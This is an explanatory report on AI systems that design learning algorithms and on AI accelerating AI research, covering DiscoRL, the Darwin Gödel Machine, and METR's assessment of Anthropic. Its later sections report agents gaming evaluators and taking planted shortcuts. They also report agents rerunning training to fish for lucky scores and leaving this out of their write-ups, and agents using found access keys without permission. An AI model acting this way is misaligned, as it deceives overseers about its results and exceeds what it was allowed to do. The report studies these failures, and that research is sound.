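Each εᵢ is a list of random numbers, σ sets the size of the random changes, and F is the score of a model trained under the changed rule. The sum moves η towards the changes that scored well. This method is simple but needs a lot of computation, because every score requires a training run. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns, citing the VeLO paper, that such experiments can take thousands of chip-months.

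Learning is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning because nobody labels the right action. An agent receives only rewards, often long after the actions that earned them. Human-designed update rules usually deal with this by training the agent to predict future reward. For example, an action might earn 1 point and lead to a situation from which the agent predicts 5 more. If later points count 0.99 times as much, DQN, a well-known rule from DeepMind, moves the agent's prediction for that action towards 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. Using one prediction to correct another is called bootstrapping.

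Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used an automated search to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. The search used only toy environments, but it produced a substitute for the prediction of future reward and a form of bootstrapping. Agents trained with the resulting learning rule learned to play Atari video games reasonably well. Five years later, a team at the same company applied the same idea on a much larger scale.

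### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call their method DiscoRL. Each agent has a policy π, which gives the probability of every action. It also produces two lists of numbers, y and z, to which nobody has assigned a meaning. The list y depends on what the agent observes, and z also depends on the action it is considering. A second neural network, the meta-network, serves as the update rule. The search works as follows:

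1. Many agents play different games, recording their observations, actions, rewards and outputs.
2. The meta-network works through each short stretch of play from the end to the beginning and produces targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ for the agent's outputs.
3. Each agent changes its weights so that its outputs move towards the targets.
4. After several such updates, the outer loop measures how much reward the agents now earn. It traces the effect back through the updates to find the meta-gradient.
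5. The outer loop adjusts the meta-network, and the agents continue under the new rule.

According to a reader's summary, *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the loss that each agent reduces in step 3 is

L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

where D measures the difference between two probability distributions. The last term trains two further outputs that people did define, including an ordinary prediction of future reward. The meta-network begins with random weights, so at first the agents receive random targets and learn nothing useful.

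By the end of the search, y and z often jumped shortly before an important event, such as a large reward, and contained information about how varied the agent's later actions would be. They also depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the reward prediction did. When Oh and colleagues disturbed the later predictions, the targets for earlier ones changed considerably, so the rule had developed its own kind of bootstrapping. DiscoRL therefore seems to have found something that human designers had not, although nobody can yet explain what every number in y and z represents.

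The team made two rules, Disco57 and Disco103. It discovered Disco57 on 57 Atari games, using 128 agents and 1,024 chip cores for 64 hours. For Disco103, it added two more collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30, and used 206 agents and 2,048 cores for 60 hours. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps in each game, or about 34 billion in total. Three ordinary experiments on a single game would use roughly as many steps as the search used on that game. The search therefore cost much less than years of human research, but far more than most university groups could afford.

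The notes report these results for new agents trained with the finished rules:

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 13.86, above all earlier published rules (used in discovery) | About the same (used in discovery) |
| ProcGen, with randomly generated levels | Above published methods | Better than Disco57 (used in discovery) |
| Crafter, a survival game | Competitive | Human level |
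| NetHack, a dungeon game | Third place on a 2021 competition's leaderboard | Better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Below Disco103 | Close to MuZero, the best human-designed method |

The Atari figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The Atari result is the weakest evidence in the table that the rule works in general, because the search had used the same 57 games. The comparison is fairer than it might seem, though, because human designers have also spent years adjusting their rules to Atari. Disco57's other results are more persuasive. It beat human-designed rules on ProcGen, although the search had never used those games. In NetHack, agents learned without the extra rewards and hand-made subtasks that competitors often add.

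Adding more varied games to the search improved the rule in almost every test. Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in future, if designers can keep supplying computing power and suitable environments.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried to run the search without human-designed games. The replacements were neural networks whose random weights determined how the state changed and which actions earned a reward. Gaspard selected 16 in which a learning agent could beat simple fixed strategies. Using DiscoRL's procedure and about 616 hours of GPU time, the search produced a rule that trained agents better than the untrained meta-network did on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. DQN did better than the new rule on all six of those. Disco103 beat DQN on only two of them, but with much smaller agents than the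 ones used to discover it. So a machine can make some useful practice material for its own search, but with this little computing, the resulting rule was not competitive. People also designed the family of random games and the selection test.

### Language models as inventors

Before language models could write reliable code, program search in reinforcement learning relied on random edits. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a search that kept a population of about 300 candidates and found good loss functions after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations. A language model's proposals are more sensible than random edits, so a search that uses one may need to test only tens of candidates.

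Goldie and colleagues left random program search out of their experiments because it is so inefficient in reinforcement learning. They compared language-model proposals with neural networks that serve as update rules, and with several ways of turning one learned rule into another. They trained the networks by evolution or meta-gradients. Then they trained second networks to imitate the first, looked for formulas that imitated them, and separately had OpenAI's o3-mini propose code. The best method depended on what the rule had to take into account:

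- One task was to design the penalty that prevents an agent's policy from changing too much in one update. The language model's versions did worst on the environments used in the search but best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to the human-designed penalty it had started from.
- For a simple optimiser with eight inputs, the language model's proposals worked best in both old and new environments.
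- For OPEN, an optimiser with 20 inputs, the language model could not make good use of the extra information. Many of its proposals produced errors, and the resulting optimiser failed badly. The evolved network worked.

Goldie and colleagues rate the evolved networks as the easiest to scale up but almost impossible to interpret. The language model's rules took little computation to find and came with an explanation in plain English, but the search needed a good human-designed rule to start from. An important weakness of the comparison is that they ran each search only once, because the searches required so much computation. Still, it suggests a trade-off that matters for foreseeability, because the method that handles complicated inputs best produces the rules that people understand least.

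AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to search for better programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs each new version and returns a score. The language models propose edits, and versions that score well become the starting points for later ones. The system can work on any problem for which someone can write an evaluator, including the design of learning algorithms.

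*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on games with hidden information, such as card games. One family of algorithms for these games tracks each move's regret, a running total of how much better that move would have done than the player's actual choices. These algorithms play each move in proportion to its positive regret. If three moves have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, they are played 75, 25 and 0 per cent of the time. AlphaEvolve produced a variant, VAD-CFR, in which the rate at which old regrets fade depends on how volatile the process is. VAD-CFR performed better than the leading human-designed algorithms.

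### A search that banned the standard methods

A language model's training data describes most existing learning algorithms, so the model might repeat them. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to prevent this by forbidding three standard mechanisms during the search in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. Candidate algorithms could not use bootstrapped predictions of reward, learn from the error between successive predictions, or divide the agent into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which evaluates them. Most successful reinforcement learning algorithms use at least one of these mechanisms.

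The language model could write the entire loss function and add other trainable parts, such as a network that predicts what happens next. Sygkounas and colleagues kept the policy network and the optimiser fixed. In 65 per cent of cases, the model rewrote one whole component of an existing rule, because small edits rarely helped and often broke the training. In the rest, it combined two rules, which the program chose partly for their scores and partly for how much their code differed.

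To score a rule, the program used it to train agents on five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, with five runs on each. It took the best result at any time during each run, averaged these results for each task, converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 1, and then averaged across the tasks. One generation of rules took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. After ten generations, the best rules from GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69, while those from Claude 4.5 Opus scored between 0.37 and 0.47. Sygkounas and colleagues continued with only the two best rules from GPT-5.2.

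The researchers then tuned the winners. A language model examined each rule and suggested a range for every constant in it. The program tried random values within these ranges and kept the best ones for each task. The final test compared the two evolved rules with four human-designed algorithms on the five original tasks and five new ones. The better evolved rule on each task beat the best applicable human-designed algorithm three times, tied twice and lost five times. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, an evolved rule scored 248, against 95 for the best human-designed algorithm. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, the better evolved rule scored 1,604 against 4,595.

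This is a respectable result for rules that could not use the standard tools, but the test was lenient. The constants were tuned separately for each task, including the five not used in the search, so those five do not show how well the rules work on a new problem without further tuning. Many agents also reached a high score and then lost it before training ended. The outer loop did not penalize this, because it counted only the best moment of each run.

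Despite the ban, the winning rules the language model found used familiar methods. One of them learns a model of its environment, uses the model to plan a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate the plans. People have long used both planning and imitation, and Sygkounas and colleagues accept that their rules are new combinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new forms of learning. The planning rule worked well without a prediction of future reward, one of the banned mechanisms. When the researchers added it, the rule's best scores got worse on all three tasks they reported, though the results varied less between runs.

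Language models do not reliably improve on human designs. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, had agents write selected parts of a training program, such as the loss function or the optimiser, and tested the result on datasets the agents had not seen. The best of three open models from 2025 produced working code in 66 per cent of attempts. On those datasets it had an Elo rating of 998, against 1,144 for ordinary human-written components, so the human version would be expected to win about 70 per cent of comparisons. When the agents had to write every part at once, the best model's success rate fell to 41 per cent. Many programs failed because of plain coding errors or because they were written for the exact dimensions of the practice data. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes.

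### Who chose the goal of the search?

Machines have clearly designed update rules. They have also designed part of the training objective, the next rung on the ladder of choices. DiscoRL's meta-network determines what its agents should predict, and the evolved rules of Sygkounas and colleagues contain their own loss functions. It is no longer plausible that only people can design a learning algorithm, or that machines can only choose from a list of human designs.

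None of these systems chose its outer objective. Real and colleagues selected the image tasks and the measure of error. DiscoRL used the rewards that came with its games, and AlphaEvolve depends on an evaluator written by a person. In the 2026 experiments by Goldie and colleagues, the software kept agents from changing the objective by restoring the fixed files before the final test. The researchers also added a third loop, in which another language model revised the agent's instructions over 30 rounds. The agents did better on new tasks when each round used a different practice task than when every round used the same one. The researchers set the goal of this loop too, which was good performance on hidden datasets.

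A system that designs a learning algorithm does not necessarily design its own. Real and colleagues say that they deliberately dropped the requirement, found in some earlier work, that a program should improve itself. In DiscoRL, the new rule trains the agents but not the meta-network. In Gaspard's version of the procedure, the meta-network is trained by Adam, a human-designed optimiser closely related to AdamW. The language models that invented update rules for small robots did not use those rules to change their own weights either. Someone could use a machine-made optimiser to train the next language model, which might then design a better optimiser, but that would require the machine to take part in a much larger research project than any of these searches.

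## Can AI systems now carry out the research that produces their successors?

AI companies now routinely use their language models to help build the next ones. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI notes that the term "recursive self-improvement" often means full automation of this research. Others use it for any process in which AI systems help to build better ones, which then help in turn. Nobody has demonstrated full automation, and the dispute is over how much work AI leaves to people and how much it speeds up research.

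### The research loop

A research agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model its instructions and tools, runs the code it writes and returns the results. The agent works in a loop:

1. The model proposes a change, such as a different loss function or a faster way to load data.
2. It writes the code for the change.
3. The scaffold runs the code, which may involve training a small model for an hour.
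4. The model reads the score and any error messages.
5. The agent keeps the change if the score has improved, drops it otherwise, and starts again.

Pro² Agent enters Kaggle competitions in much this way. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, describe a run on software that AI developers use. They left Google's Gemini 4 Argon model alone for 11 hours to find and fix slow code in a framework for building agents, which has about 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 automatic tests. Engineers reviewed its six proposed changes in the morning, rejected four and put two into the product. Those two cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40 per cent and also reduced the time to load the package.

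That run improved a tool for building agents. To improve itself, an agent has to apply the loop to whatever determines its own abilities: its scaffold, its training data or the learning algorithm that set its weights. The scaffold is the easiest place to start because changing it does not require training a new language model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite, and such proofs are hardly ever available for real software. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which all use the same language model but have different scaffolds. Each round goes as follows:

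1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that solve many problems and have produced few offspring so far.
2. A language model studies the parent's failures and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
5. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

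Keeping the weaker agents helps because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, compared with 20.0 per cent for the agent the researchers had written. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were sensible, and a programmer could read them. They included a tool for viewing part of a file and a routine that generates several solutions and selects the best.

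The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, and it improved less. This suggests that agents that had become better at programming had also become better at improving agents. But the system only rewrote the program around a trained language model. It did not change the model's weights or design an update rule for training one. People chose the benchmark. The researchers also fixed the rules for maintaining the archive and selecting parents, and left changing those rules to future work.

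The Darwin Gödel Machine's successors have relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. Suppose one agent solves 45 per cent of problems and its descendants average 40, while another solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 50. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to select the first as a parent because of its score, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second. People still wrote the measure that the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses. Live-SWE-Agent has no archive and rewrites its tools while it works on a problem, so its scaffold can change from task to task. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents go furthest, since they can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which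 also reports that they improved in more than one domain. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* applies similar ideas to evolve an optimiser, so in this case an agent does design part of a learning algorithm.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) places such systems on a three-level scale that Yampolskiy proposed in 2015.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | Changes its code without necessarily getting better | A virus that alters itself to avoid detection |
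| Weak self-improvement | Improves within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns | Neural architecture search |
| Strong self-improvement | Improves its own ability to improve | A Gödel machine, in theory |

DiscoRL and AlphaEvolve belong in the middle row because people wrote their search procedures and the searches did not revise them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to place because its agents became better at editing, which is a form of strong self-improvement, while the rest of the search stayed fixed. Hyperagents come closer to the top row because they can rewrite the editing procedure, but this helps little once the language model inside them can no longer produce better edits. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top level.

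*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly distinguishes between improving at one task, improving the system permanently and improving the process of improvement. A company that uses an older language model to help train a new one can improve the part that these experiments left unchanged. Most of the evidence about whether this is happening comes from the companies themselves.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

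Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of this code, and the engineer directs and reviews it. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

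METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, tried to find out whether the models themselves were improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free.

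The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had climbed this index since October 2025 with their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The result depends considerably on what the comparison includes. The table also includes an earlier estimate, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes from one of Anthropic's model reports.

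| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at its former rate, in one year. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. This wider range is a better guide than the confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty within one method. The result with all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz adds that the released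 models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably had more influence in late 2025. This guess matters more to the question of self-improvement than the benchmark trend does, but it is much harder for outsiders to check. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", so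 outsiders might still disagree if they saw it.

METR disclosed other weaknesses in the assessment. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These disclosures make the assessment more credible than a company's account of itself, but they cannot replace the missing evidence.

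Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy as setting a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a threshold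 of 2 leaves a lot of room for judgement.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must have sped up researchers far more than twofold. Suppose that growth in training compute and better algorithms each normally contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute grows no faster than usual, doubling the total from two units to four requires better algorithms to contribute three units, triple their normal amount.

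Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling this rate with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates the multiple at four to nine at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The calculation is consistent with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

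Such reports deserve caution. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools in May, the median respondent thought the tools had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR had some reason to think even these estimates were too high. Controlled experiments have also become difficult. In February, METR (2026) found that a new trial with software developers was giving unreliable results, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most, so the trial would have underestimated the speed-up.

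In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort leads to better models. Davidson thinks the assessment considerably strengthens the case for the first stage but is weaker evidence for the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. Davidson also thinks some recent progress came from advances such as reinforcement learning, which let the same effort improve models more. If so, AI needed to supply less labour than Cotra's calculation implies.

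### Google's two statements

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was taking over some parts of the research while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. Both can be true because an engineer can steer a change by telling an agent in one sentence what to fix, and the agent might then write 500 lines of code.

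On 29 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, writes that this involves AI systems helping researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and he said Google would keep human oversight.

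AI can contribute substantially to progress without making it faster than before. Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index. Improvements have since become harder to find, so the same staff would now gain only 7 points a year on their own, but AI adds 3. The index still rises by 10 points a year, so it shows no acceleration even though AI accounts for 30% of the gain.

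*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds a mathematical model from similar considerations. A more capable model makes later research more productive, but the development process as a whole may keep only part of this gain, and only after a delay. Further improvements also become harder. For example, a ten-week project might need four weeks for programming and six for training runs and tests. If AI makes the programming four times as fast, the project still takes seven weeks, so the overall speed-up is only about 1.4 times. *Recursive Criticality* also points out that the feedback from better models to faster research can be strong even when many people are still involved, if they evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently. The 88 per cent figure is therefore not enough to show whether AI is speeding up research.

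Kavukcuoglu was also talking partly about release dates. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance of speed and depth. A laboratory can release such versions more often without its best model improving any faster. Three of the four came out after the October report, so the interview may also reflect experience gained since then.

Decrypt reports that Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. If Kavukcuoglu meant that self-improvement explains Argon's gains too, the two accounts disagree about the cause. The October report is the better evidence on pace because it is based on a measured trend, while "major factor" is not quantified. Anthropic and Google may also differ. AI writes much of the code at both companies, yet only Anthropic appears to have sped up substantially,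 so the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how far it has automated research.

### Code, experiments, learning algorithms and goals

Writing code is the most automated part of AI research, as the figures from both companies show. Running experiments is almost as automated. Agents such as Pro² Agent and YouTube's also choose which experiment to try next within a single project. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. But when METR examined Anthropic, it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers there described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon do so.

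*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results from the hardest public test of whether agents can design a learning algorithm from start to finish. The research group Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and their language models had finished training too early for the paper to be in their training data.

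OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain by a generous measure. Its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that did not come from the method. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A person therefore had to check every result, which reduces the labour such an agent saves.

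Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did not match the human result either. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial version of the published method, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. So the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and implementing one.

The comparison is harsh on the agents in one respect, because researchers publish the methods that work, and many human projects with 3,000 hours of computing time would also fail to produce one. Epoch tested only one method. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Epoch's agents also had to organise the whole project, whereas people did this for DiscoRL and the other searches described in the last section.

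AI systems are weakest at tasks whose results a program cannot check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length had been doubling every four months in METR's original measurements, and that some abilities continue to improve exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer, as it can in mathematics and coding. It may take months to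 find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

The failed evaluations are direct evidence about the evaluation procedure, the top rung of the ladder of choices. People still do most of the work on that procedure and, according to AISI, still set the research priorities. But a model can influence its successor without choosing any official goal. For example, if it writes part of the training data, its habits and mistakes can pass to the next model unless someone notices them. AISI warns that each generation of AI systems shapes the next more as the systems do more of the work.

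## How predictable have systems with machine-made learning rules proved to be?

If choosing its own learning algorithm made a machine's actions unforeseeable, systems with machine-made update rules should have surprised people much more than other systems have. Nobody has counted the surprises from both kinds of system, but researchers have recorded many, and it is usually possible to tell whether the learning algorithm caused them or the score people gave the system to optimize. Other researchers have measured how much small changes affect training, and a November 2026 study tested a machine-made rule on tasks unlike those used in the search that found it.

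### Surprises that began with a flawed score

The best-known early collection of surprises comes from digital evolution, a field that includes the genetic programming that worried Matthias. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for stories and published a selection from the 90 they received. Some of the evolved designs exposed hidden bugs in the researchers' own code. Lehman and colleagues call the selection a "greatest hits" collection, and it can't be used to estimate how often evolution surprises people, because researchers don't submit stories about experiments that went as planned.

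The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), covers other kinds of machine learning, with 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. In one, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. It succeeded in 40 per cent of games, far more than earlier agents, without ever leaving the first level. The test for success checked only what the screen showed, and the agent had learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance, until a monster next to it looked like the Oracle.

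People wrote that test, and its flaw was there whatever algorithm trained the agent. But the algorithm also mattered, because earlier ones had not found the flaw. The researchers suspected that theirs explored the game more thoroughly, since part of its reward came from a language model's judgement of what counts as progress. A better learning algorithm, whether designed by a person or a machine, is therefore more likely to find the flaws in a given score.

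Research agents have more ways to raise a score because they can change the experiment itself. *RecEvolve* (2026) describes an agent working to improve a recommendation model. In training, the model had to pick out the item a user had chosen from the other items in the same batch of data. The agent cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000, which raised the odds of a correct random guess from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 1,000. The score went up although the model was no better. People noticed and restored the old setting.

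*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a similar failure in a search for programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. One evolved program scored well by keeping everything, because the evaluator did not check whether it stayed within the limit. The researchers added that check, and later threw out a second high-scoring program that had broken another unenforced rule. Such gaps in evaluators seem to be common. *AgentDiscover* (2026) found that agents could game several evaluators from earlier work on algorithm discovery, and corrected those evaluators. Some of the gains reported in that field may therefore be smaller than they look.

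The score was faulty in all of these cases, but a faulty score does not fully explain why an agent breaks a stated rule. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to turn a raw language model into one that does well on a chosen benchmark. The instructions forbade training on the test questions and submitting a different model. Some agents broke these rules anyway, and some used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. The researchers used a language model to look for cheating, and any run it caught received only the raw model's score.

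Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted such shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* to measure how often agents take them. In one task, each row of a table belongs to a user, and the number to predict includes a hidden amount that differs from user to user. The same users appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a user's past average instead of learning how the other columns relate to the answer. This raises the public score but fails on a hidden test with new users.

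Seven agents took a shortcut in 57 per cent of runs. The rate was 83 per cent on the task with the users and 16 per cent on a task with nothing to learn, where the labels were coin flips. A warning in the instructions lowered the overall rate by only 6 percentage points. In most of the runs with a shortcut, the agents had recognised it as one. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate ranged from 47 to 77 per cent between agents on identical tasks, so the flawed public score does not fully explain the shortcuts.

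Prasad and colleagues could foresee the kind of failure because they had planted its cause, and they could measure how often it happened. They could not predict whether a particular run would go wrong, since the same agent sometimes took a shortcut and sometimes ignored it. All seven agents run on language models that people trained with largely human-designed methods, so these experiments give indirect evidence about machine-made learning rules. They are relevant because a search for such a rule also uses a score, which may have similar flaws.

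### A research agent that rewrote itself

The nearest thing to a direct comparison concerns an agent's program code, not an update rule. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an outer agent propose 99 rewrites of a simple research agent over eight days. The program kept a rewrite only if the new agent did better on data that the agent could not see, and it kept seven. The researchers, who work at Weco AI, then compared the result with an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

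One of the comparisons measured reward hacking. Each agent wrote faster versions of small routines for graphics processors and saw only how fast each routine ran by itself. The researchers then put the routines into complete training programs to measure how much of the speed gain remained. The original simple agent hacked the score in 55 per cent of 38 cases, the self-rewritten agent in 32 per cent and the human-built one in 39 per cent. The search had not selected for less hacking. But the gap between 39 and 32 per cent is only three cases, so it is safer to say that the self-rewritten agent was no worse than the human-built one.

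The self-rewritten agent's results also varied less than the human-built agent's in one test, a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search. Two versions of the self-rewritten agent made the same family of changes in all three runs, with nearly identical gains. The human-built agent found a comparable solution in at most one run, and its other results were scattered. The self-rewritten agent's results would therefore have been easier to predict.

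That agent was not easy to understand, however. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which of its parts improve performance and which are leftovers. One part, a rule for avoiding candidates with lucky scores, never changed a decision. Another repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The researchers point out that the system fixed the script instead of exploiting it. That is reassuring, but the agent's code still changed how one of its own tasks was scored, and most people would want to keep that power for themselves. The self-improvement process was also less consistent than the agent it produced. One further run of the whole procedure accepted only two rewrites, and another accepted only four.

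### How much can a tiny change matter?

A flawed score can make a system do the wrong thing quite reliably. A different kind of unpredictability arises when a tiny change in the training leads to a different result. With a machine-made rule, this could happen in the search for the rule, in the training that uses it, or in both.

A search that uses meta-gradients has to trace the effect of a small change in the rule through every training step. An effect that grows by 10% at each step is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, while one that shrinks by 10% at each step almost disappears. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, used a small neural network as the update rule and had it train other networks to read handwritten digits. They then changed the rule's weights slightly and plotted how well the trained networks did. The curve was smooth after a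 few training steps, but after many steps it had jagged stretches where two almost identical rules gave quite different results.

They had chosen this example from ten candidates to make the problem visible, and many random changes to the rule had hardly any effect. Averaging the results over many slightly different versions of the rule made the jagged curve smooth again. Similar trouble appeared when they trained a simulated robot and when they packed discs into a box, so the problem is not specific to machine-made learning rules.

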